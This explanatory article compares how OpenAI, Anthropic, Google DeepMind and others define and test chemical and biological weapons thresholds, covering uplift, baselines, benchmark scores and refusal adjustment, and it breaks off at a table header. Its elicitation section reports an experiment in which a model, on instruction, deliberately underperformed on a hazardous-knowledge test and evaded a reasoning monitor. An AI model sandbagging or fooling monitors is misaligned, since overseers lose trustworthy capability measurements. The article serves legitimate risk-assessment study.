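# Preparedness frameworks: how AI developers track whether their models help people build chemical and biological weapons

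## What preparedness frameworks are and how they came about

A preparedness framework is an AI developer's published policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The developer names abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for these abilities and commits to having certain protections in place before it releases a model that has them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The policies are similar despite their different names, and "framework" is the usual word for all of them.

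These policies deal with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A poisoning that killed ten people would fall below this deliberately high threshold, and OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its ordinary safety measures.

### The if-then idea

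Every framework centres on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give a stricter version with numerical thresholds for both risk and protection. The developer picks a measure of risk, such as a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a measure of protection, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches. Once a model reaches the chosen level of risk, the developer has to show the matching level of protection. If it can't, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can. Stelling and colleagues also want the developer to explain why that level of protection keeps the remaining risk below a limit it has stated in advance. Few developers state such a limit in measurable terms.

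Conditional promises are appealing partly because people can sign them without agreeing on when, or whether, AI will become much use to weapon-makers. They also suit a danger that leaves little room for trial and error. Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get that chance, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global.

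An if-then commitment depends on tests to show whether its condition has been met. A developer whose tests miss a dangerous capability can release the model without breaking its promise. The promised response can also be vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most important decisions, including whether to pause. In their view, the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own risk management than as commitments outsiders can hold it to.

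Those scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which can be better or worse than what the companies do, against a standard drawn from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only the result of an impossible standard.

### Uplift, novices and laboratory skill

For weapons, the "if" concerns what a model adds to what a person could already do. Libraries hold a great deal of dangerous biology, and a model that recites a textbook gives nothing to a person who owns the textbook. The usual word for the added ability is uplift, and OpenAI's phrase is "counterfactual assistance". One simple way to write it is:

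uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success without it)

Both terms refer to the same person or, in practice, to two groups of similar people. In a hypothetical example, if 2 in 100 people could finish a task alone and 5 in 100 could finish it with a model's help, the uplift is three percentage points. Saying that the model made success two and a half times as likely describes the same result but sounds much more alarming.

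How much risk a model seems to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If the baseline were instead the rival models people can use today, each new model would add only a little to the one before, and many small increases could bring the whole industry to a dangerous level of capability without any single model crossing a threshold. Stelling and colleagues raise a related worry that standards could slip across the industry because several developers measure their risk against their competitors'.

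The risk also depends on who receives the help. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more than the average person has. A former biology student would probably qualify. There are far more novices than experts, so a model that helps novices with known weapons increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Experts already have the training, so the concern is that a model might help them invent new weapons, which would make the worst possible attack worse. OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, roughly follow this split.

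Much of the argument about novices is about tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but rarely write down. An experienced biologist can see that a cell culture looks unhealthy, or guess which step went wrong when an experiment fails. People mostly learn this by working next to someone who already knows it. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a weapon, a model that produces excellent text may provide little uplift, because the novice still lacks the practical skill. But a model can also answer questions while the person works and comment on photographs of the results, which is at least part of what a good supervisor does. OpenAI evidently takes that possibility seriously, since its description of the biological and chemical category covers skill-building and help with laboratory work as well as access to expert knowledge. Researchers can't settle this disagreement with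 a written exam, so they have to watch people attempt the work.

### Why biology gets more attention than chemistry

The frameworks usually put biological and chemical weapons in one category, but developers spend more of their effort on biological weapons. OpenAI does so because biological weapons could do more severe harm. An attacker who wants to harm more people with a chemical agent has to make and spread more of it, whereas a contagious pathogen reproduces and spreads on its own. OpenAI's worst case is a new agent as deadly and as easily transmitted as those in the most dangerous class on the list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The company thinks millions of people could die if the ability to make such an agent spreads.

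OpenAI therefore prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category, while promising to build safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons. This shortcut is reasonable if models' abilities in biology and chemistry rise together, as they probably do in models trained on most of the scientific literature. It would fail for a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

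### The steps of the work

Before any testing, a developer has to choose which dangers to track. OpenAI applies five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the model's ability to the harm.
- Someone can build tests that follow the ability closely.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
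- The harm is immediate, or nobody could do much to remedy it once it had begun.

Biological and chemical weapons met all five, as did cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not, and OpenAI keeps them on a list for further study.

From there the work runs through a cycle. Companies divide it up differently, but the steps are much the same.

1. **Threat model.** Specialists describe how the harm could come about: who the attacker is, what that person lacks, and which of the missing pieces a model could supply.
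2. **Threshold.** The developer turns the threat model into a described level of ability that will trigger safeguards.
3. **Tests.** Its staff measure the model, mostly on harmless or partial skills, because nobody can safely test the dangerous task itself.
4. **Decision.** Someone judges whether the results mean that the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.
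5. **Safeguards.** The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters, and secures the model's files against theft.
6. **Monitoring.** After release, staff and automated systems watch for misuse and for new ways around the safeguards.
7. **Report.** The developer publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and the safeguards.
8. **Outside check.** People independent of the company test the model themselves or review the company's reasoning.

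In practice, these steps don't follow a strict order. Developers test during training and again before release, and they may have to rework the filters if users find a way around them months later. Anyone can read the thresholds and the system card, but the testing and the decision take place inside the company. Unless outside assessors have had access, readers have only the company's own account of both.

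### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At an international AI summit of governments and companies in Seoul that same month, a number of companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve frameworks by 2025, with titles including "frontier AI framework", "AI risk management framework" and "safety and security framework". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs since.

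| Developer | Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.3 (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025), with a rewrite under way |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 2026) |

Anthropic has revised its policy most often, and the version history in Anthropic (2023) gives some idea of how such a policy works in practice. After the first year, the company reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months because, the company argued, rushing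 made the tests worse. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that introduced periodic Risk Reports covering all deployed models. Three smaller updates followed by the end of May, and the last of them changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

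Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. The post announced the framework's third version in September 2025. An update in April 2026 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, intended to identify less extreme risks sooner.

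OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with new laws, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

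In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. On August 18, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the company's reason, which was that the document fits poorly with the systems it now builds. Both news accounts date most of the text to 2023, although OpenAI revised it in 2025. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),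 writing that it would "evolve" the framework to join up its safeguards across training and deployment.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still sorts the biological tests into those for High and those for Critical. Version 2 is therefore the version to rely on for now, though it may soon be replaced. The pressure to change it came from cyberattacks, and nothing in OpenAI's August announcements suggests the company had lost confidence in its biological thresholds.

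### Where the strongest models now stand

When OpenAI issued version 2 in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology, but that it was "on the cusp" of models that could. That July it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had switched on the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the corresponding threshold.

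Treating models as High in biology and chemistry began as a precaution and has become routine. OpenAI gave all three of its GPT-5.6 models that rating, including the smaller ones. In November 2026 it did the same for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Leading developers already run their strongest models on the assumption that a novice could get real help from them with a known threat. A company can make this assumption without having shown that any novice would succeed.

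Now that models are assumed to reach High, attention has moved to Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a new chemical or biological weapon, or could carry out the whole process without people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) noted a small net gain on the tests for Critical and doubted that the models belonged at that level, but was "not so confident that they don't".

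## How the frameworks define a dangerous level of help

A developer defining when a model is too useful to people building weapons has to specify who receives the help, what they are trying to do, how much the model adds, and what to compare it with. Each choice can change whether a model counts as dangerous. For example, a model that guides a biology graduate through a known procedure looks dangerous compared with a library, but looks harmless if the comparison is with last year's chatbots.

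The large developers' definitions are more alike than their different terms suggest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the members' biological thresholds as slight variations on one idea. A model reaches the threshold when it gives people with little scientific training significant help in getting, making or using a biological weapon, beyond what other resources offer them. Several members also watch for help to trained experts, but the Forum found full agreement only on help to people with little training.

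### OpenAI: High and Critical

Before anyone drafts a threshold, OpenAI narrows the list of dangers it tracks with five criteria: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Even a very severe danger can be left off the list if it isn't measurable. When OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, it explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it never suggested that a nuclear weapon would do too little harm.

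A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline for comparison is a novice without the model who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because this novice never runs into a paywall or missing software, a model has to help more to reach High.

A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class on the CDC's list. It is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. In this second case the threat only has to be "regulated or novel", so a model that could produce a long-known controlled pathogen by itself would qualify. OpenAI gives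 no baseline year for either criterion.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the best indication of how much help counts as "meaningful". It repeats the High and Critical wordings as Tiers 2 and 3 and adds a lower Tier 1, which covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines and models that give experts minor uplift. OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which many readers would have expected in a higher tier. The Tier 2 examples describe help that resembles a direct conversation with a specialist, is hard for a non-specialist to find online, and is accurate enough for the person to fix what went wrong.

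### Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. The policy gives its two chemical and biological thresholds only descriptive titles. Anthropic's system cards label them CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

Anthropic's CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's definition of High is similar but mentions only creating the threat, not using it.

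Anthropic's earlier wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reprinted in May 2025, was more exact in some ways. It covered obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, so help with any one of these could count. Testers were also to assume an attacker who had funding and up to a year but started without specialist knowledge, and to use the online resources of 2023 as the baseline. The current CB-1 includes none of these assumptions, so anyone applying it has to supply them.

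CB-2 has moved the other way. It applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. In a world with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to take a new agent from design to deployment. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. The weapon must also be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

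That wording dates from May 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' policies, the previous version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. It looks like more than a clarification, because a model that made such a team much faster without replacing the specialist the team lacked could plausibly have met the old description but would not meet the new one. However, the new version is much easier to argue about, because it specifies what the model has to do.

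### Google DeepMind: Critical and Tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats under one Critical Capability Level. A model reaches this level if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

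Google DeepMind's framework classifies attackers by their resources, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's classify them mainly by training. Google DeepMind's therefore puts a student and a virologist in the same group if both have little money. It also has no separate CBRN level for experts who design novel weapons, so it has no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical or Anthropic's CB-2. Its wording doesn't cover help to a well-funded expert team, which is the case CB-2 is meant to address.

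The Tracked Capability Level, added in April 2026, applies to the same actors and scenarios but to a lesser harm, a "material risk" of attacks that could be "significant but not severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier trigger but objects that the company never explains what separates significant from severe in practice. An outsider therefore can't tell which level would cover an attack that killed fifty people. OpenAI had done the opposite a year earlier, deleting its "low" and "medium" levels because its staff weren't using them in their work.

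### Where other developers differ

A model meets Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reprinted it in 2025, if it provides expert-level interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. "Reliably" sets a higher bar than any of the wordings above. Amazon also compares the model with other publicly available research and tools, without tying the comparison to a particular year.

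Microsoft's framework starts at a lower level of help than the others. Its Medium level covers some assistance to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat, which the other companies mostly leave out. Its High level covers meaningful help to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with a general science education working on a known one.

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, identifies the scenarios that could produce them, and then considers what a model contributes. Version 1.1 of its framework set the threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed this to "substantially contribute", which is a much lower threshold. Under the old one, two models that could enable the same scenario might both have stayed below it, because neither was unique.

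| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | How much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work | A highly dangerous new threat, or full production of a regulated or new biological one | Enables the expert, or needs no human | No year given |
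| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, a science degree | Making or obtaining known weapons, and deploying them | "Significantly help" | No year given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-funded teams with recent PhDs | Novel weapons on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN attacks causing significant harm | "Material risk" | No generative AI |
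| Google DeepMind, Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN attacks causing severe harm | "Additional expected harm" | No generative AI |
| Amazon (2025 wording) | Non-experts | Producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | "Material uplift", with reliable success | Other public research and tools |

### Capability and risk

Most of these are capability thresholds. They describe what a model could help someone do if nothing stood in the way. A risk threshold would instead limit the harm expected in the world, for example as a number of deaths per year. A simple formula shows how far apart the two can be:

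added expected harm = attempts × share of attackers who get past the safeguards × uplift × harm per successful attack

A capability threshold mainly concerns uplift, which is how much a model helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The other factors that determine harm can change while the model stays the same. For example, a model might add very little harm when it runs on a company's servers behind good filters, but far more if the company releases it as a file that anyone can download and modify.

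Developers choose capability thresholds as a compromise between measuring risk and measuring training computation, because they can test whether a model has reached one. The Frontier Model Forum thinks risk thresholds measure the right thing but are hard to use reliably, since nobody can estimate the likelihood of future attacks with much confidence. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of a model's abilities in biology. The Forum adds that information alone may not be enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials, so crossing a capability threshold should mainly prompt closer assessment or stronger safeguards.

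In practice, the frameworks mix the two ideas. OpenAI lists an associated risk for each capability. For High, the risk is that non-state terrorists will attack more often with known agents. Google DeepMind writes expected harm into the threshold itself, then assesses the risk before and after safeguards. Anthropic pairs each threshold with an argument that it thinks any frontier developer should be able to make. For CB-1, the argument is that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model.

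Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer must make a case about risk, and the standard for that case is usually also qualitative. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind's must make it "acceptable". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards didn't specify a level of assurance.

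OpenAI publishes figures for harm, but they don't determine its capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of victims, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Yet both documents use the same wording for help to novices. If OpenAI had based the tolerable level of help on the size of the harm, the two thresholds would probably differ.

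### Three hard cases

Suppose a model enables one novice in 1,000 to make a known weapon and does nothing for the other 999. OpenAI's High threshold covers help that enables "novice" actors to create threats. The model is below that threshold if "novice" means a typical novice, but above it if any novice counts. The word "reliably" in Amazon's threshold suggests that the model is below it. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "expected harm", which means multiplying the terms in the formula. With invented figures of 50 attempts a year, no safeguards and 5,000 deaths per success, the model adds 250 expected deaths a year (50 × 0.001 × 5,000). With one attempt a year, it adds five. The result depends heavily on how many people would try, which no capability test can measure.

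Such a model would also be hard to detect. If nobody succeeds in a trial of *n* people, the usual rule of thumb is that the true success rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 participants, all of whom failed.

Now suppose a model saves an expert six months on a known weapon that the expert could have made anyway. This is not a far-fetched case. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessments, lists among the findings on Claude Mythos Preview that it can save "even experts substantial time". Time matters to an attacker, because a shorter project costs less and gives the police fewer chances to notice it. Yet most of the wordings miss it:

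- OpenAI's High is about novices, and its Critical is about new threats or full automation. The Frontier Governance Framework would probably put the model in Tier 1, if six months counts as "minor uplift".
- CB-2 requires the model to replace a specialist, and this expert is already present. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programmes did mention "substantially accelerating existing processes", though a lone expert would not have met that one either.
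- Microsoft's Medium level fits the case well.

Leaving out the time a model saves experts is reasonable in one respect, because almost every useful scientific tool saves them time, and a threshold that every good research assistant crossed would be of no use to a developer. But this defence is weaker for a saving of six months than for one of six days, and apart from Microsoft's Medium level, these wordings barely distinguish the two.

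The baselines lead to opposite conclusions about the last case, a model that is no better than today's search engines but clearly better than the tools of 2021. Amazon compares the model with what is publicly available now, so the model adds nothing. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and today's search engines include AI-written answers, so the model could count as adding help. OpenAI's documents place a model with minimal advantage over "search engines" in Tier 1, but the same model also fits Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help that the tools of 2021 could not. It seems most sensible to apply the higher tier, since otherwise the fixed year would have no effect.

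Comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed year keeps many small improvements from going unnoticed, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that this baseline may prove too inflexible in the long run. The comparison gets less realistic every year because real attackers have current tools, and refusing a question doesn't protect anyone when any search engine will find the answer. It also gets harder to test, because researchers have to recreate an internet without AI for the comparison group.

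Some companies classify a model's capability against a fixed baseline but consider what other models can currently do when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protections, but only if it announces the change, keeps its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind also takes rival models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

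### Whether a threshold needs a number

One objection to these definitions is that "meaningful" and "significantly" don't commit companies to anything. Two companies could run the same trial, get the same result and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its policy. A company in a hurry to release a model could interpret the words in its own favor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, found that every threshold it compared relied on "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and warned that this subjectivity makes it harder to compare safety standards between companies. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help people agree about the risks of AI, but it admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of its 2026 rewrite, that this "did not play out in practice".

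The developers reply that nobody yet knows what the number should be. Anthropic writes that AI is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024 it had already given up tests fixed in advance, saying they could miss new dangers or be triggered too early. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" while the science develops.

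The formula partly supports this reply. Suppose, for illustration, that a government decided to tolerate ten expected deaths a year from a model with no safeguards. With 50 attempts a year and 5,000 deaths per success, the largest permissible uplift would be 1 in 25,000. With one attempt a year, it would be 1 in 500. Nobody knows the number of attempts, so a policy that stated either figure would seem much more scientific than it was.

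However, a developer could publish a provisional number without pretending to be certain. It could state its guesses about attackers and harm, give the uplift that follows from them, and let critics challenge those guesses, revising the figure when one is shown to be wrong. This is at least possible, since Amazon has backed its own threshold with numerical criteria. The difficulty of choosing a percentage also doesn't explain why CB-1 no longer specifies how much time and money the attacker has.

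CB-2 suggests that a threshold can be made more precise without a percentage. Whether a model could replace one of a few hundred specialists is still a matter of judgment, but people outside the company can try to answer it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, written by outside reviewers, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the threshold, but concluded that an evaluation of that depth would be too shallow for stronger models.

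Another proposal, from *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model removes. The post points out that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons for a model it had judged to be below CB-2, so important decisions already happen between the two thresholds. A developer might record separately whether the model helps people obtain materials, whether it helps them troubleshoot laboratory work, and whether it can run research on its own. Assessors who disagreed could then find out which bottleneck they disagreed about, though someone would still have to decide how much help counts at each one.

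## Automated tests of biological knowledge and design ability

To apply a threshold written in words, a developer needs something it can measure. Developers mostly use proxy tests, which measure harmless or partial skills instead of the dangerous task. In most of these tests, software asks the model questions and marks its answers, so the developer can repeat them on every new model. OpenAI also sets an indicative threshold for each test, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability.

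OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, describes ten automated biology tests. The card accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model OpenAI had made widely available. Four of the tests are for the High capability level, four are for Critical, and OpenAI was retiring the other two. OpenAI chose the tests by guessing where people get stuck. It thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the obstacles for experts trying to make something new include having the idea and designing the pathogen.

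### Troubleshooting laboratory work

| Test for High | Questions | Human comparison | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, choose every true statement | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, four options each | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
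| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, written by PhD-level virologists for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Blind guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Because the scoring is this strict, even the virologists averaged only 22.1%, although they could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas. The 78th percentile among them was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

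In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider this test much more informative than the other common ones because its questions target practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses.

Ho and Berg think less of ProtocolQA, a test from the research organisation FutureHouse. FutureHouse took published laboratory protocols and inserted a serious error into each. The questions describe the failed result and ask how to fix it. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic. Astra fell short of the threshold on this test even with its refusals counted as correct. But Ho and Berg doubt that the inserted errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

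OpenAI built the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions, which OpenAI has never published, cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down the relevant papers' authors or know people in the field. Others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. The 80% threshold is the score a person would get by giving the experts' most common answer to every question. It is usually harder to reach than a single expert's score, because a mistake that only one expert makes doesn't change the most common answer.

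For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions about each protocol, based on a realistic mistake such as poor mixing technique. Nobody can look these protocols up, so the test avoids the main weakness of ProtocolQA.

The human comparisons are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. With twelve experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third-best and fourth-best scores, so the 36.4% threshold depends heavily on two people. A different twelve experts could easily have moved it by several points. Astra's lead on the virology test is too large for that to matter much, but on other tests some models come very close to the threshold. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family, scored 79.2% on the 60-question tacit knowledge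 test, which is 0.8 points, or less than half a question, from the threshold.

Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High.

### What to do with a refused question

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology questions or to give a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Both lower a model's score on a knowledge test, making it look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct answers.

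The effect was largest on the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI publishes only percentages, but 63.33% of 60 questions is 38 and 90% is 54. If the whole adjustment comes from refusals and safe completions, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, declined 16 and got six wrong. That gives three possible scores:

- Refusals count as wrong: 38 ÷ 60 = 63.3%
- Refusals count as correct: (38 + 16) ÷ 60 = 90.0%
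- Refusals are left out: 38 ÷ (60 − 16) = 86.4%

These counts are reconstructions. GPT-6 Sol's score of 79.2% would be 47.5 questions, so OpenAI can't always be simply counting right answers. For that model, OpenAI used the most common answer from 32 attempts at each question, and ties may explain the half question.

The first score is too low if Astra knew any of the answers it withheld, and the second is too high if it would have got any of them wrong. The 80% threshold requires 48 correct answers. Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, so it would have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to at least ten of the 16 it declined. Random guessing would have given it about four. At least ten seems likely given how well it did on the other questions, unless it mostly refused the hardest ones.

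Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but it makes models hard to compare over time. Training a model to refuse more raises its adjusted score without teaching it any biology, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

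SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which works well if those questions are about as hard as the rest. That assumption is doubtful when a model refuses a large share of a test. In one assessment, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than a new OpenAI model on the questions they answered in two of its tests, but they had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. A model that refuses 90% of a test is scored on only one question in ten, presumably the ones that looked least dangerous, so a higher score is weak evidence that it knows more.

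### Bringing out a model's full ability

Developers can avoid this arithmetic by testing a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also calls these versions "railfree" and explains that they have no system-level guardrails or trained tendency to refuse. OpenAI used one for several of Astra's Critical tests because it had trained the ordinary model to refuse in many of the areas they covered. For the High tests, it relied on adjusted scores.

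Using a helpful-only model is one part of elicitation, a tester's effort to bring out everything a model can do. Elicitation also depends on the prompts, the tools the model can use and how long it may work. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but measures everyday safety at the lowest setting because most people use the models at that setting.

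However, OpenAI calls Astra's results a lower bound. Even if a company records the best score it gets from a model at its highest setting, someone else could get a better one. OpenAI lists longer runs, better prompts, different supporting software and further training as ways to do this. OpenAI itself made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology research, by training GPT-5.5 further. A specialised version of a model could therefore do more than tests of the general model show.

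A score will also be too low if the model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on 400 questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had deliberately got wrong. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

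GPT-6.2 Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and OpenAI reports no sign that it held back on the biological tests. Still, the experiment makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be. Mowshowitz had the same worry about Astra's biology scores, though his came from a general concern about sandbagging, not from anything in the scores.

### Predicting the results of experiments

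In the Critical tests, unlike the High tests, the model gets data from real experiments and has to predict results that the testers have held back. Biologists go through a lot of trial and error to modify proteins or viruses, and a model that could predict which changes will work would spare them much of it.

| Test for Critical | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, helpful-only |
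|---|---|---|---|---|---|
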